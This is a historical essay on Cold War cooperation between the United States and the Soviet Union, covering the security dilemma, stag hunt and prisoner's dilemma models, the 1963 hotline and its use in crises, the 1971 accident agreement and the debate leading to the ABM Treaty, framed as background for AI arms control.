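# Common security and Cold War cooperation between rivals, and what carries over to advanced AI

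## Before 1962: two enemies and a danger they shared

The Cold War was the contest between the United States and the Soviet Union that began soon after the Second World War and ended in 1991. The two states led opposing alliances, disagreed about how to run an economy and a government, and armed for a nuclear war against each other. From the early 1960s they also cooperated to prevent that war. In 1982 an international commission under the Swedish politician Olof Palme gave the name "common security" to the doctrine that in the nuclear age a state can be secure only if its adversary is too. In *The Path to AI Arms Control* (2023), the former secretary of state Henry Kissinger and the political scientist Graham Allison drew on the Cold War record to urge the United States and China to discuss limits on artificial intelligence.

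In the 1950s, the American and Soviet governments were each certain that the other was its enemy. President Dwight Eisenhower told Winston Churchill in November 1956 that the Soviets were "implacably hostile and seeking our destruction", in a letter that the International Churchill Society (2015) has reprinted. Analysts at NATO (1954), the Western military alliance, had looked for a softening in Moscow after Stalin's death and found its "basic hostility" unchanged. Soviet leaders described the West in similar terms. Georgy Malenkov told the Moscow city council that the Marshall Plan, the American aid programme for Western Europe, aimed to militarise the continent by force and led directly to a new world war, according to a New Zealand newspaper report, *Russia Does Not Want War, Is Sure Of Her Might, Says Deputy-Premier* (1949). He was speaking on a state anniversary, so the speech is weak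 evidence of what he privately believed, but it does show what Soviet citizens heard.

Meanwhile, nuclear weapons became a danger larger than the dispute itself. The Soviet Union tested an atomic bomb in 1949, and within a few years both countries had hydrogen bombs, which raised explosive yields from thousands of tons of TNT to millions. Intercontinental missiles, which arrived at the end of the 1950s, could cross the planet in about 30 minutes. Kissinger and Allison cite a 1962 American intelligence estimate that even after a successful American first strike, Soviet retaliation might kill 62 million Americans, about a third of the population. The United States still had far more warheads than the Soviet Union, but that lead no longer kept it safe.

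### Two ways of seeing the danger

Officials in both capitals could rank the dangers in two ways. In the adversary frame, the main danger to a country is the rival state. In the shared-danger frame, it is something that threatens both rivals at once, as nuclear war did. Officials can agree that the rival is hostile and that a war with it would ruin both sides, yet disagree about what to do. If their government offers to forgo a weapon, an official who thinks first about war will call the offer prudent, while one who thinks first about the rival will call it weak and expect the rival to press harder.

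Malenkov's career shows how sharp that disagreement could become. In a speech as premier in August 1953, he said the Soviet Union had the hydrogen bomb, attacked American policy and denied that a third world war was inevitable. In *Telegram from British Ambassador to the Soviet Union*, Gascoigne (1953) welcomed the denial with some satisfaction, but suspected that Moscow wanted calmer relations partly to isolate the United States and divide NATO. In March 1954, Malenkov went further and said that a third world war "would mean the destruction of world civilization". TIME's *Facing the Facts* pointed out the following week that Soviet leaders had until then taught that such a war would destroy only capitalism.

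Malenkov's colleagues condemned the remark as "theoretically mistaken and politically harmful" in a text of 8 February 1955 from the Wilson Center's archive. They argued that talk of the end of civilization would make people passive and so help imperialists who counted on frightening them. The charge can't be read as pure doctrine, because Malenkov was losing a power struggle that month and the text also attacks views on light industry that his colleagues blamed on his speech. But his rivals did judge that they could use the remark against him.

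American politicians faced a similar risk. Jervis recalled in *Arms Control, Stability, and Causes of War* that memories of Senator McCarthy's hunt for communists were still fresh in the late 1950s, and anyone who spoke of common interests with Moscow could sound "soft on Communism".

### The security dilemma and deterrence

Two states can frighten each other into an arms race even if neither plans to attack. In this situation, called a security dilemma, what one state does to feel safer makes its rival less safe, so the rival responds in kind. Herz (1950), in *Idealist Internationalism and the Security Dilemma*, traced the process to groups that live side by side with no authority above them. Each group has to worry about attack, so it gathers power. This makes the others less safe, and they prepare for the worst, which confirms the first group's worries.

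The process affects governments more strongly when they do not recognize it. *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma* (Jervis, 1978) illustrates this with Secretary of State Dean Acheson's testimony at the US Senate's 1949 hearings on the NATO treaty. Acheson said the treaty was aimed solely at armed aggression, and that any country that felt threatened by it should remember the biblical line about the guilty who flee when no one pursues them. A government that reasons this way assumes its rival knows its arms are defensive. When the rival arms in response, the government takes this as proof of aggressive intent.

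British leaders made the opposite mistake in the 1930s. With the origins of the First World War in mind, they treated Hitler as a man with limited grievances whom fair treatment would satisfy. Jervis thought their policy was well designed for a Germany that accepted the existing order, but disastrous with the Germany they faced. A government that understands the security dilemma must therefore still judge whether its rival is frightened or ambitious, on evidence that usually fits both readings.

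In the meantime, both superpowers relied on deterrence, which means preventing an attack by threatening harm out of proportion to anything the attacker could gain. A state must be able to carry out the threat, and the other side must believe that it would. In November 1956, after the Soviet premier had threatened London and Paris with rockets during the Suez crisis, the American general Alfred Gruenther said the rockets would not destroy the West's capacity to retaliate. "No nation is going to press that button if it means suicide," he said, as quoted in TIME's *As Day Follows Night*. Western governments had by then built their plans around such threats. Eden wrote in *Letter From Prime Minister Eden to President Eisenhower* that the alliance now relied on nuclear weapons both to deter aggression and to deal with it if it came.

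Two sides are mutually vulnerable when each can destroy the other even after suffering a first strike. Jervis argued that this eases the security dilemma, contrary to what one would expect. Although no one can defend a country against a large nuclear attack, the result resembles a world in which defence is easy. Both sides can hold a secure retaliatory force at the same time. Neither has to match every weapon the other builds, because protecting missiles costs much less than trying to destroy them. In a crisis, neither gains by shooting first. All this depends on weapons that can survive an attack, because unprotected missiles create a reason to launch early.

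Both superpowers were vulnerable, but each still needed a reputation for resolve to protect its allies and interests far from home. A government that did not respond to a Soviet build-up therefore had to consider whether it would look weak.

### Two games

Jervis used two games to work out when states in this position can cooperate. In both, A and B choose at the same time between restraint and arming. Each state ranks the outcomes from 1 (best) to 4 (worst), with A's ranking listed first.

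The stag hunt comes from the philosopher Jean-Jacques Rousseau. If all the hunters keep to their posts, they will catch a stag, but if one runs off after a rabbit, he gets the rabbit and the others get nothing.

| Stag hunt | B restrains itself | B arms |
|---|---|---|
| A restrains itself | 1, 1 | 4, 2 |
| A arms | 2, 4 | 3, 3 |

The prisoner's dilemma is named after two suspects who are questioned separately. Each does better by betraying the other, whatever the other does.

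| Prisoner's dilemma | B restrains itself | B arms |
|---|---|---|
| A restrains itself | 2, 2 | 4, 1 |
| A arms | 1, 4 | 3, 3 |

The tables differ only in how a player ranks mutual restraint against arming alone. In the prisoner's dilemma, a state would most like to be the only one armed, so it arms whatever the other state does. Both states end up armed, which is their third choice, although both would prefer mutual restraint, their second. Reassurance doesn't help in a single round. In the stag hunt, a state wants restraint as long as it expects the same from the other side, so only doubt about the other side prevents it.

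The more A stands to lose by trusting B wrongly, the surer it must be of B before showing restraint. Suppose, for illustration, that in a stag hunt A's payoff is 10 if both sides show restraint, 8 if only A arms, 4 if both arm, and 0 if only B arms. If p is the probability that B will show restraint, A should do the same when 10p is greater than 8p + 4(1 − p), which means when p is above two-thirds. If the 0 becomes −100, to represent the loss of the country, A has to be more than 98 per cent sure.

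Americans disagreed on this point when they debated a crash programme to build the hydrogen bomb. In Jervis's account, opponents thought their country's margin of safety was wide enough to survive even a Soviet lead. Advocates answered that if the Russians got the weapon first, "catastrophe becomes all but certain". A secure retaliatory force makes misplaced trust less dangerous, and a state that has one can wait to see what its rival does. Inspection also helps, as does dividing a large bargain into small steps, so that each side can check on the other before taking the next one. Even in the prisoner's dilemma, cooperation becomes more likely if the players expect to keep meeting indefinitely, because a player who cheats for a small gain today may lose years of cooperation.

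Scholars have disagreed about which game the superpowers were playing. The psychologist Morton Deutsch saw the race for the hydrogen bomb as a prisoner's dilemma, in which the temptation to get ahead and the fear of falling behind both pushed each side to arm. Plous (1985), in *Perceptual Illusions and Military Realities*, tested that model by surveying the United States Senate and people standing in for the Soviet elite, and came to doubt it. Plous (1993), in *The Nuclear Arms Race*, instead proposed a "perceptual dilemma", in which each side likes mutual reductions best but believes that the other would rather arm alone. The evidence for this is indirect. In the later survey, Australian and Israeli parliamentarians guessed what American and Soviet leaders wanted, and both studies came decades after the arms race began. *The Theory of Games and the Problem of International Cooperation* rejects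 both games as usually inadequate, because the general problem is how to enforce agreements where no authority exists to do it.

The dispute may matter less for policy than it seems, because a state that cannot tell whether its rival is greedy or merely distrustful has reason to want inspection either way.

### The argument for arms control

Both governments had offered plans for general and complete disarmament during the 1950s, each with its steps in an order the other was sure to refuse. In the summer of 1960 a group of scholars in Cambridge, Massachusetts, looked for something more modest. The economist Thomas Schelling and his younger colleague Morton Halperin collected the results in a short book, *Strategy and Arms Control* (1961), which Michael Krepon quotes at length in Arms Control Wonk's *Heroes of Arms Control* (2019). They wrote that enemies shared an interest in avoiding a war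 that neither wanted, in limiting its scope and violence if it came anyway, and in reducing the costs and risks of preparing for it, so military relations between them were not a matter of "pure conflict and opposition". Eisenhower had already raised the problem of cost in *Letter From Eisenhower to John Foster Dulles*, his secretary of state. He worried that Americans would tire of the huge expense and refuse to pay, or that the government would have to impose dangerous controls on them.

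Even hardened cold warriors accepted that the superpowers could negotiate about some things. The new claim, Jervis observed, was that they had major reasons to cooperate on military policy itself, where everyone had supposed the conflict to be greatest. According to *Arms Control and Cooperative Security* (Larsen and Wirtz, 2009), people had previously assumed that tension must ease before serious agreements could follow. The new school held that the danger of annihilation was reason enough to seek agreements while the conflict continued.

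Its central example was what Schelling called the reciprocal fear of surprise attack. Suppose that striking first gives a large advantage and that both sides think war is likely. Even a peaceful government may then conclude that it will be attacked if it does not attack first. It readies its forces, and its rival sees this and does the same. Each side now has more reason to fear the other, and war can follow even if neither wants it.

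The remedy was to protect retaliatory forces well enough that a government could wait before using them. Schelling (1960), in *Reciprocal Measures for Arms Stabilization*, compared two such forces to an exchange of hostages, because each government had to behave well to keep its own population safe. This implies, oddly, that a country may be safer when its enemy's missiles are hard to destroy. Some American analysts said around 1960 that hardened Soviet missiles would be good for both sides, though Jervis noted that the early literature on arms control seldom put it so bluntly.

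Disarmament is the reduction or abolition of weapons. Many of its supporters regarded weapons as the main cause of war. Arms control means agreed limits on weapons or their use, accepted by states that may remain enemies. It can leave arsenals the same size, or even allow more of a weapon that makes a first strike less tempting. Schelling and Halperin used the term more loosely, to include tacit understandings and restraint by one side alone, and some advocates of disarmament thought them traitors to the cause. A confidence-building measure, such as a direct line between leaders or advance notice of a missile test, does not limit weapons. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (Fujimoto and Benz, 2026) describes the purpose of confidence-building measures as reducing risk through openness and cooperation.

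The argument holds even when the rival is aggressive, because an aggressive state can still stumble into a war it did not want. That leaves some ground for cooperation. But Jervis conceded that the more aggressive the rival, the less often good arms control will also be good military policy. The United States wanted more than its own survival. It had promised to defend West Berlin, deep inside communist East Germany, and a threat to bring about one's own destruction to defend a city is hard to believe.

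Schelling's answer to that problem was hard to reconcile with his book, *Strategy and Arms Control*. In July 1961, during a crisis over Berlin, President John F. Kennedy read a memorandum in which Schelling advised that any use of nuclear weapons there should serve to frighten the Soviet leadership and bargain with it, whatever targets were destroyed. Members of Kennedy's administration had been sent the book within weeks of his inauguration. Gavin (2026), in *Strategic Stability and Its Limits*, compares the two texts and finds that Schelling recommended both stability and the deliberate manipulation of risk. Both recommendations rest on a shared fear of war. Once both sides fear war more than any other outcome, each can try to make the other back down by appearing readier to risk it, as in the game of chicken, where two drivers race towards each other and the first to swerve loses. The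 Pentagon official Paul Nitze thought the scheme a "mug's game" because three American weapons might bring six in reply, and six might bring twelve, until one side decided to strike first in earnest.

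## 1962 to 1971: the missile crisis, the hotline and measures against accidental war

In October 1962, fifteen months after Kennedy read Schelling's memorandum on Berlin, he and the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev confronted each other over Cuba. Khrushchev had secretly sent nuclear missiles to the island, and on 22 October Kennedy announced a naval blockade to stop further shipments. Neither man wanted a nuclear war. Each needed to know what the other would accept, but they had no fast, private way to ask.

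Diplomatic messages travelled to the two embassies over commercial telegraph lines. Staff had to encode, send, decode, translate and deliver each one, which often took hours, according to an August 1963 news report reprinted in Dead Presidents Daily (2007). In his letter of 26 October, *Khrushchev to Kennedy* (1962), Khrushchev called the blockade piracy, accused Kennedy of tying "the knot of war" in a rope, and urged that they both stop pulling on its ends. He offered a bargain: if the United States promised not to invade Cuba, Soviet forces would have no reason to stay there. A messenger took the letter to the American embassy in Moscow at 4:43 p.m. (9:43 a.m. in Washington). The embassy translated it and sent it at 7 p.m. It reached the White House at 9:15 p.m. Washington time, eleven and a half hours after the messenger brought it to the embassy. Transmission took about nine of those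 hours.

Khrushchev's son Sergei, in American Heritage's *How My Father and President Kennedy Saved The World* (2002), blamed technical faults at Moscow's central telegraph office. By his account, his father had meant to demand that the United States also remove its missiles from Turkey and Italy. Khrushchev dropped the demand when a Soviet agent reported that a journalist had talked of an invasion within two days. The next morning he read that the invasion was off and decided he had offered too much. He put the demand about Turkey back and sent the new letter by radio, hoping it would overtake the old one. It arrived second, and White House officials wondered whether Khrushchev had been overthrown.

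Kennedy answered the first letter with *Telegram of President Kennedy's Reply to Chairman Khrushchev's Letter* (1962), which he gave to the Soviet embassy and the press at the same time. Khrushchev accepted over Moscow radio on 28 October. Anatoly Dobrynin, the Soviet ambassador in Washington, reported to Moscow that Khrushchev's instructions reached him an hour and a half after the broadcast (Dobrynin, 1962). Kennedy responded to the broadcast without waiting for the official text, and wrote that events had been close to becoming "unmanageable" (*Department of State Telegram Conveying President Kennedy's Reply to Chairman Khrushchev*, 1962).

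Radio was fast, but anyone could listen, and part of the settlement depended on secrecy. Robert Kennedy, the president's brother, had privately told Dobrynin that the United States would look favourably on removing the missiles in Turkey. When they met on 28 October, Robert Kennedy again asked Dobrynin to keep that agreement strictly secret.

Slow telegrams caused only some of the confusion. On 27 October Soviet officers in Cuba shot down an American U-2 spy plane without orders from Moscow. Kennedy could not tell whether the Soviet position had hardened, and Khrushchev took the incident as a sign that he was losing control of his own forces. The next day Soviet intelligence reported that Kennedy would speak on television at five o'clock. The leaders meeting outside Moscow expected him to announce an invasion, so they rushed to broadcast their acceptance about an hour before the scheduled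 speech. American television was only going to repeat his speech of 22 October.

Sergei Khrushchev was writing forty years later and as a loyal son, but the telegrams support his account of the delays. A direct line would have kept the leaders' letters from crossing. It would have helped Kennedy understand the loss of the U-2 only if Nikita Khrushchev already knew what had happened and Kennedy believed his explanation.

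### How the hotline worked

Schelling and Jess Gorkin, the editor of the American magazine *Parade*, had proposed a direct link between the leaders in 1958, according to *The Soviet Use of the Moscow-Washington Hotline in the Six-Day War* (Simon and Simon 2017). In 1962 both governments included the idea in their draft disarmament treaties, but Moscow would not separate it from the rest of its disarmament programme until after the missile crisis. On 5 April 1963 Soviet negotiators surprised Washington by accepting an American proposal for the link alone (Miller 2020, *Nuclear Hotlines*). The two governments signed the agreement in Geneva on 20 June 1963 and opened the line on 30 August. Kennedy (1963) called it a "limited but practical step".

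The hotline carried written messages by teleprinter. It was never a telephone line, as *The Washington-Moscow Hotline* (2012) points out, although many people imagine a red telephone on the president's desk. Early proposals were for a telephone, but officials feared that leaders on the phone might lose their tempers, phrase something badly or be poorly translated. Written messages gave both sides time to think. Each leader wrote in his own language and the receiving side translated, so Washington sent Moscow four sets of teleprinters with Latin letters, and Moscow sent four Cyrillic sets in return.

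The technical annex, which appears in the Aerospace Corporation's *Memorandum of Understanding* (1963), set out two routes. The main one was a telegraph cable from Washington to Moscow through London, Copenhagen, Stockholm and Helsinki. A radio circuit through Tangier carried the operators' service messages and took over if the cable failed. Both circuits could carry traffic in both directions at once. The United States paid for the cable between Washington and London, the Soviet Union paid for the cable between Helsinki and Moscow, and they split the cost of the section between London and Helsinki.

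The cable passed through four other countries, so its messages needed encryption, but neither government wanted to show the other its cipher machines. They instead used a Norwegian machine that took its key from a punched paper tape, according to the National Cryptologic Foundation's *On This Date in Cryptologic History* (2024). A teleprinter represents each character as five positions on a tape, each either punched (1) or blank (0). The machine compares each position with the same position in a random character on the key tape, and sends 0 if they match and 1 if they differ. If the message character is 10110 and the key is 01100, the machine sends 11010. The receiver repeats the comparison with a copy of the key tape and gets 10110 back.

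If the key is truly random and the operators never use it twice, an eavesdropper without the tape learns nothing about the content. The secrecy depends entirely on the tape, so a government could share the machine without revealing anything about its other codes. Each side made the key tapes for its own outgoing messages and delivered copies through its embassy in the other capital.

The American terminal was in the Pentagon, where military operators and translators watched it around the clock. According to 27east's *High-Stakes Hotline*, they tested it every hour with passages from Shakespeare and Mark Twain and short encyclopedia articles. When a Soviet message came in, they translated it and sent the original and the translation to the White House. If the message warned of an imminent disaster, such as an accidental nuclear strike, they were to telephone the gist before finishing the translation.

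### What the leaders told their publics

Ten days before the signing, Kennedy explained his policy in his *American University Commencement Address* (1963). He told the graduates that Americans found communism repugnant, but that both sides had a "mutually deep interest" in peace and in halting the arms race. He was asking Americans to recognize a danger they shared with the Soviet Union, not to admire it. He said the planned hotline would guard against delay and "misreadings of the other's actions". He also announced new talks on banning nuclear tests, and said the United States would not test in the atmosphere as long as other states did not. Americans paid the speech little attention, according to American University, but Khrushchev received it warmly.

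Less than two months later, the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain signed the Limited Test Ban Treaty, which banned their nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in outer space and under water, where other countries could detect an explosion from a distance. Underground tests remained legal because Washington and Moscow could not agree on how many inspections each should allow on its soil. The treaty ended most radioactive fallout from their tests but did little to slow the arms race, and each superpower carried out more tests after 1963 than before.

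Kennedy was enlarging the American arsenal throughout this period. In a speech in Fort Worth on the morning of his death in November 1963, he said his administration had raised the number of planned Polaris missile submarines from 24 to 41 and doubled the number of nuclear weapons in its alert forces. Some of this fitted the arms controllers' advice to protect retaliatory forces, since submarines at sea were very hard for an enemy to find. The buildup went well beyond that purpose, but it helped Kennedy at home, where he needed two-thirds of the Senate to approve the test ban treaty. The Joint Chiefs of Staff, the heads of the armed services, supported it on condition that the United States kept up a vigorous programme of underground tests and stayed ready to resume the kinds of test the treaty banned. The Senate approved it by 80 votes to 19.

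Khrushchev had to defend his policy against a communist ally. In June 1963 Peking Review (1963) published a letter from the Chinese Communist Party that challenged Moscow's leadership of the communist movement. The Soviet Communist Party's Central Committee (CPSU Central Committee, 1963) replied in *Pravda* on 14 July, the day before the test ban negotiators met in Moscow. It argued that war had to be prevented because "the atomic bomb does not draw class distinctions". A nuclear strike on a capitalist country, it said, would kill millions of workers for every monopolist, and if workers died along with their exploiters, nobody would be left to build socialism.

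In the same letter the Soviet leaders favoured "the destruction of imperialism and capitalism" and promised to use nuclear weapons if the West attacked. They said they expected to win through class struggle in each country, and that a world war would destroy what they hoped to win. Malenkov's rivals had condemned a similar idea in 1955. The Soviet leaders now rejected one of those rivals' objections, attributing it to the Chinese, who reportedly feared that such talk would have a "paralyzing" effect on the masses.

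China's leaders thought Moscow was basing its policy on fear of the bomb. By the Soviet account, they called the bomb a "paper tiger", held that war would last as long as imperialism did, and said that the struggle for peace hindered revolution. They accused Khrushchev of recklessness in sending missiles to Cuba and of capitulation in withdrawing them, and said that nobody could believe the imperialists' word. Moscow had every reason to make these views look reckless, but the worry about capitulation was serious, and American hardliners likewise expected a rival to press harder after a concession. The CPSU Central Committee answered that agreements with Washington rested on "sober calculation", not belief, and that eight months after the crisis the United States had still not invaded Cuba. When the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union signed the test ban, Beijing denounced it as a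 fraud that protected their nuclear monopoly. China tested its own bomb in October 1964.

### The hotline in war

The hotline had its first serious use in June 1967, when Israel fought Egypt, Syria and Jordan. Moscow had helped cause the crisis by sending Egypt a false report on 12 May that Israeli troops were massing on the Syrian border. Neither superpower used the line during the next three weeks, when diplomacy might still have stopped the war. After the fighting began on 5 June, Premier Alexei Kosygin and President Lyndon Johnson exchanged 19 messages in six days, none longer than 500 words. Kosygin began all but one of the exchanges.

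Simon and Simon went through the messages day by day. They suspect that Soviet leaders drafted the first message before the war began, partly because it mentioned only Israel and Egypt, although Syria and Jordan had been fighting for hours. It contained no urgent news or definite proposal, and they think it may have been an attempt to gain time for the Arab armies. This interpretation is plausible, but they had very little evidence about how Moscow wrote its messages.

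Some later exchanges changed the other side's behaviour. On 6 June Johnson complained to Kosygin that Soviet newspapers were accusing the United States of taking part in the attack on Egypt, and reminded him that the Soviet Union knew where the American aircraft carriers were. American diplomats had already made the same complaint with little effect. This time Moscow checked with its ships in the Mediterranean, whose crews had seen no American planes join the fighting, and the charge disappeared from the Soviet press. Kosygin never told Johnson the result, so American officials went on rebutting the story.

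Two days later Israeli forces attacked an American intelligence ship, the *Liberty*. Johnson used the hotline so that Moscow would not mistake the American response for an intervention in the war. Kosygin passed the message to Egypt and told Johnson that he had done so.

The hotline contributed less to the ceasefire, which ambassadors negotiated at the United Nations in New York. On 6 June Kosygin used it to send a position that Soviet leaders had apparently agreed on about ten hours earlier. By the time Johnson's reply reached Moscow, the American ambassador in New York was already meeting his Soviet counterpart, and he relayed the reply's contents himself.

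The most dangerous exchange came on 10 June, as Israeli troops advanced into Syria. Kosygin warned that if the fighting did not stop within hours, Moscow would act on its own, with military force if necessary, and that the superpowers might collide in a "grave catastrophe". Johnson ordered the American Sixth Fleet closer to the Syrian coast but made no threat in his written replies. He told Kosygin that Israel was about to stop and did not intend to take Damascus, and asked him to use his influence with the Syrians. The two men exchanged six messages in a little over three hours, and the fighting ended that day.

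Simon and Simon credit the outcome mainly to level-headed American officials. Miller notes that Israel had by then captured the Golan Heights and was ready to halt anyway, and judges that the hotline made the crisis worse at one critical moment. The hotline may have both hurt and helped, since it carried Kosygin's ultimatum, which raised the danger, and then let Johnson calm him faster than an embassy could have.

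In December 1971, during a war between India and Pakistan, President Richard Nixon used the hotline to warn Moscow, which was backing India, that time was short if they were to avoid "consequences neither of us want". Kissinger, then his national security adviser, later wrote that they sent the message "to keep up the pressure". The two governments used the line again during the Arab-Israeli war of October 1973, when American forces went on alert. President Jimmy Carter said he had used it for his toughest message as president, after the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan in 1979.

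### Whether a hotline prevents escalation

Simon and Simon count eleven known episodes in which either superpower used the hotline during the Cold War. None ended in nuclear war, but that is weak evidence that the hotline prevented one, because the superpowers also survived the Cuban crisis before it existed and later crises in which they didn't use it.

In 1967, the hotline messages helped most when one leader had a fact that the other lacked and could check, such as where the carriers were or why American planes had taken off. They were least useful when the two sides wanted different things, and could not make Moscow and Washington agree on how far Israel should withdraw.

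A leader also has to know what is happening and be able to influence it. On 10 June Kosygin complained that Johnson's assurances about an Israeli ceasefire did not match events in Syria. A suspicious reader may struggle to tell whether a president is poorly informed or lying. Johnson also had limited control over Israel, as Kosygin had over Syria.

The rest of the government also has to work fast enough to inform its leaders' decisions. On the day of the ultimatum, Moscow told Boris Sedov, a KGB officer in Washington, to sound out an American official informally about how the United States would respond if Soviet forces intervened. The two men met for lunch only after the leaders had settled the matter. If the exchange of messages had gone badly, Soviet leaders would have had to decide what to do without the information they had asked Sedov to get.

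Trust matters too, although hotlines exist for moments when there is little of it. Miller quotes a Chatham House study's conclusion that hotlines work only if each side believes the other wants to resolve the crisis. Simon and Simon are more hopeful. In *Trusting through the Moscow-Washington hotline*, they argue that leaders who distrust each other can still build temporary trust if they use the line privately, use no other channel and agree that they are in a crisis. Kosygin and Johnson used the line privately, but their diplomats used several other channels throughout the war.

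A hotline is as useful for threats as for reassurance, and for the same reasons. A message arrives quickly and clearly comes from the other side's leader. Because it is private, the recipient can back down without public humiliation. A leader who wants the other side to back down has to make his intentions clear, and Kosygin and Nixon both used the hotline to do so. A clear enough threat may even prevent a war, but it does so through fear of escalation, and each side has to rely on the other to back down in time.

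### The agreements of September 1971

Johnson had improvised when he told Kosygin about the *Liberty*. The Accidents Measures Agreement, which the two governments signed on 30 September 1971, made some notifications of this kind compulsory. They had negotiated it alongside their first talks on limiting strategic weapons. Each promised to maintain safeguards against the accidental or unauthorized use of its nuclear weapons. If an unexplained incident threatened to set off a nuclear weapon and create a risk of war, the government concerned had to inform the other at once and try to make the weapon harmless. Each side also had to report unidentified objects on its missile warning systems, or signs of interference with them, if these could create such a risk. It had to give advance notice of any missile test that would travel beyond its territory towards the other country. They would use the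 hotline for urgent messages.

The agreement was a confidence-building measure, since it limited no weapons. It required more candour than the hotline agreement, because a government might have to admit to its enemy that it had lost control of a bomb. Each side still decided for itself whether an incident was serious enough to report, and the agreement did not provide for inspections.

On the same day they agreed to add satellite circuits to the hotline, whose cable was vulnerable to damage. The satellite link came into service in January 1978. Until then they kept the original circuits running, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Annex to the Agreement Between the United States of America*. An agreement in 1984 added facsimile machines so that the leaders could send each other maps and charts. The machines replaced the teleprinters later in the decade, and email was added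 in 2008.

Schelling thought a line between the capitals might be needed most to stop a nuclear war that had already begun. But the strategic analyst Desmond Ball, whom Miller cites, concluded in 1991 that even the improved hotline would probably not survive a large nuclear exchange. Schelling also complained in 1984 that the hotline had led to few other preparations for calming a crisis.

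## 1967 to 1972: the ABM Treaty and the decision to stay vulnerable

While some negotiators settled the accident agreement of September 1971, others worked on the harder problem of limiting the weapons themselves. In May 1972 Nixon and the Soviet leader Leonid Brezhnev signed a treaty on anti-ballistic missiles (ABMs), which intercept incoming warheads. Each government gave up trying to shield its whole population from the other's missiles. Five years earlier, Premier Kosygin had been shocked when the Americans argued for a similar limit.

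### Why a shield could lead to more missiles

A missile defence can threaten a rival even though its interceptors could never hurt anyone on the ground. If a country can strike first and then shoot down the missiles its rival has left, the rival can no longer count on retaliating.

Suppose country A has 200 warheads left after country B strikes first, and each of B's interceptors stops its target with probability 0.8. With 100 interceptors, B can fire at half the warheads. It stops about 80, and about 120 arrive. With 1,000 interceptors, B can fire five at each warhead. The chance that a warhead gets past all five is 0.2⁵, or about 1 in 3,000. Probably none of the 200 arrives, so A can no longer deter B.

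A therefore builds more missiles. To land 120 warheads against 1,000 interceptors, it needs about 780 warheads to survive the first strike, because B can then fire two interceptors at only about 220 of them and one at each of the rest. Both countries have now spent a great deal, and B is as exposed as it was with 100 interceptors. B may also wonder whether A built such a large force to strike first.

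The shield also makes a crisis more dangerous. Suppose A has 1,000 warheads and B has 1,000 interceptors. If A fires all its warheads first, B has one interceptor for each, and about 200 warheads get through. If A waits and loses 800 warheads on the ground, B has five interceptors for each of the remaining 200, and almost none get through. A therefore has a strong reason to fire first, and B knows that A does.

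Robert McNamara, the American defence secretary, did this kind of calculation for real forces in late 1966. The Soviet Union was building interceptors around Moscow. The Joint Chiefs wanted an American system called Nike-X, and Congress had added about $168 million to the administration's request so that production could begin. In his *Draft Memorandum From Secretary of Defense McNamara to President Johnson*, McNamara estimated how many Americans would die if the Soviet Union struck first in 1976.

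| American deaths (millions) | Moscow does not respond | Moscow adds missiles |
|---|---|---|
| No Nike-X | 100 | 100 |
| Lighter defence, about $10 billion | 15 | 90 |
| Heavier defence, about $20 billion | 10 | 75 |

The case for building either system rested on the middle column, which assumes that Moscow would do nothing in response. McNamara thought that "most unrealistic." The right-hand column assumes that Moscow added 200 mobile missiles to offset the lighter system, or 650 to offset the heavier one.

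McNamara's figures showed that missiles were cheaper than defences only if Soviet leaders thought a relatively low number of American deaths would deter Washington. People often left out this condition and summed up his argument as a claim that missiles are cheaper than defences. If 22 million deaths were enough, one dollar of Soviet missiles could cancel four dollars of American defence. At 44 million the costs were equal, and at 66 million the Soviet Union would have to spend more than the United States. His conclusion depended on Moscow's willingness to pay, which he considered virtually certain.

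He also doubted that Nike-X would work as well as assumed in the table. Decoys might fool the radars, and a nuclear explosion high in the atmosphere could blind them. Programmers would have to foresee every kind of attack, and nobody could test the system against a large one.

The United States was already reacting to a nationwide Soviet missile defence that did not exist. American intelligence agencies expected about 96 launchers around Moscow and disagreed about whether a second system, in the north-west, was meant to stop missiles or aircraft. Because new weapons took years to build, McNamara planned as if the Soviet Union would defend all its main cities. As a hedge, the Pentagon was developing multiple independently targetable re-entry vehicles (MIRVs), which allow one missile to send several warheads to different targets. MIRVs are the cheapest way to overcome a missile defence. In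 the example above, A could overwhelm B's 1,000 interceptors by putting four warheads on each of its 200 surviving missiles, without building any new launchers. The Soviet Union never built a nationwide defence, but the United States deployed the MIRVs.

### Kosygin's objection

American officials had been suggesting a mutual ban on missile defences to Dobrynin and other Soviet officials since January 1964. The idea also reached Moscow through Pugwash, a series of conferences where scientists from both blocs had met since 1957. In *On Libya Antimissile defense*, Timerbaev (2023) writes that he was a young diplomat in the Soviet Foreign Ministry when his superior, Kirill Novikov, told him to collect these proposals in a file. Novikov believed that an effective nationwide shield was practically impossible and that trying to build one would provoke the Americans into adding missiles.

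Around the start of 1966, Timerbaev took the matter to the foreign minister, Andrei Gromyko, who signed a proposal for a full government review. Aleksandr Shchukin, a scientist who had helped shape the Soviet missile defence programme, soon summoned Timerbaev to the Kremlin and asked him more than once, "How can one forbid defense?" Even so, in March 1966 Moscow told Dobrynin to find out whether Washington would limit defences and offensive missiles together. William Foster, the head of the American arms control agency, was unenthusiastic about combining them.

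Timerbaev was writing some forty years later, gives his own ministry the most credit, and dates the American deployment of MIRVs several years too early. But a record from the time supports his claim that senior people in Moscow understood the argument well before they accepted it in public. The State Department's *British Discussions with the Soviets on ABMs* (1967) contains notes that an American official copied from the British account of a conversation about missile defence between Kosygin and the British prime minister, Harold Wilson, in London in February 1967. Kosygin called the American position "obscurantism and misanthropy" and asked what kind of philosophy concerned itself with "killing people in the cheapest possible way". He also said he fully understood that one side's defences stimulated the other to build new offensive weapons. He said he did not want to develop ABM systems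 because they were very costly, but he worried that if both sides gave them up, the savings would go into more missiles.

Kosygin met President Johnson that June in Glassboro, New Jersey, two weeks after they had exchanged hotline messages about the war in the Middle East. Johnson brought McNamara, who explained over lunch why defences were destabilizing. The National Security Archive's *Strategic Stability During Middle Cold War* (2021) quotes him as saying, "What an insane road we are both following." Kosygin's reply is famous as "defense is moral, aggression is immoral!", the version that ChinaTalk's *Cold War Lessons for AI Dialogue* takes from the historian Hal Brands. In the drier American summary, Read's *Paper Prepared by the Executive Secretary of the Department of State*, Kosygin argued that offensive weapons were the real source of tension, and said he would agree with McNamara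 if the two governments considered offence and defence together.

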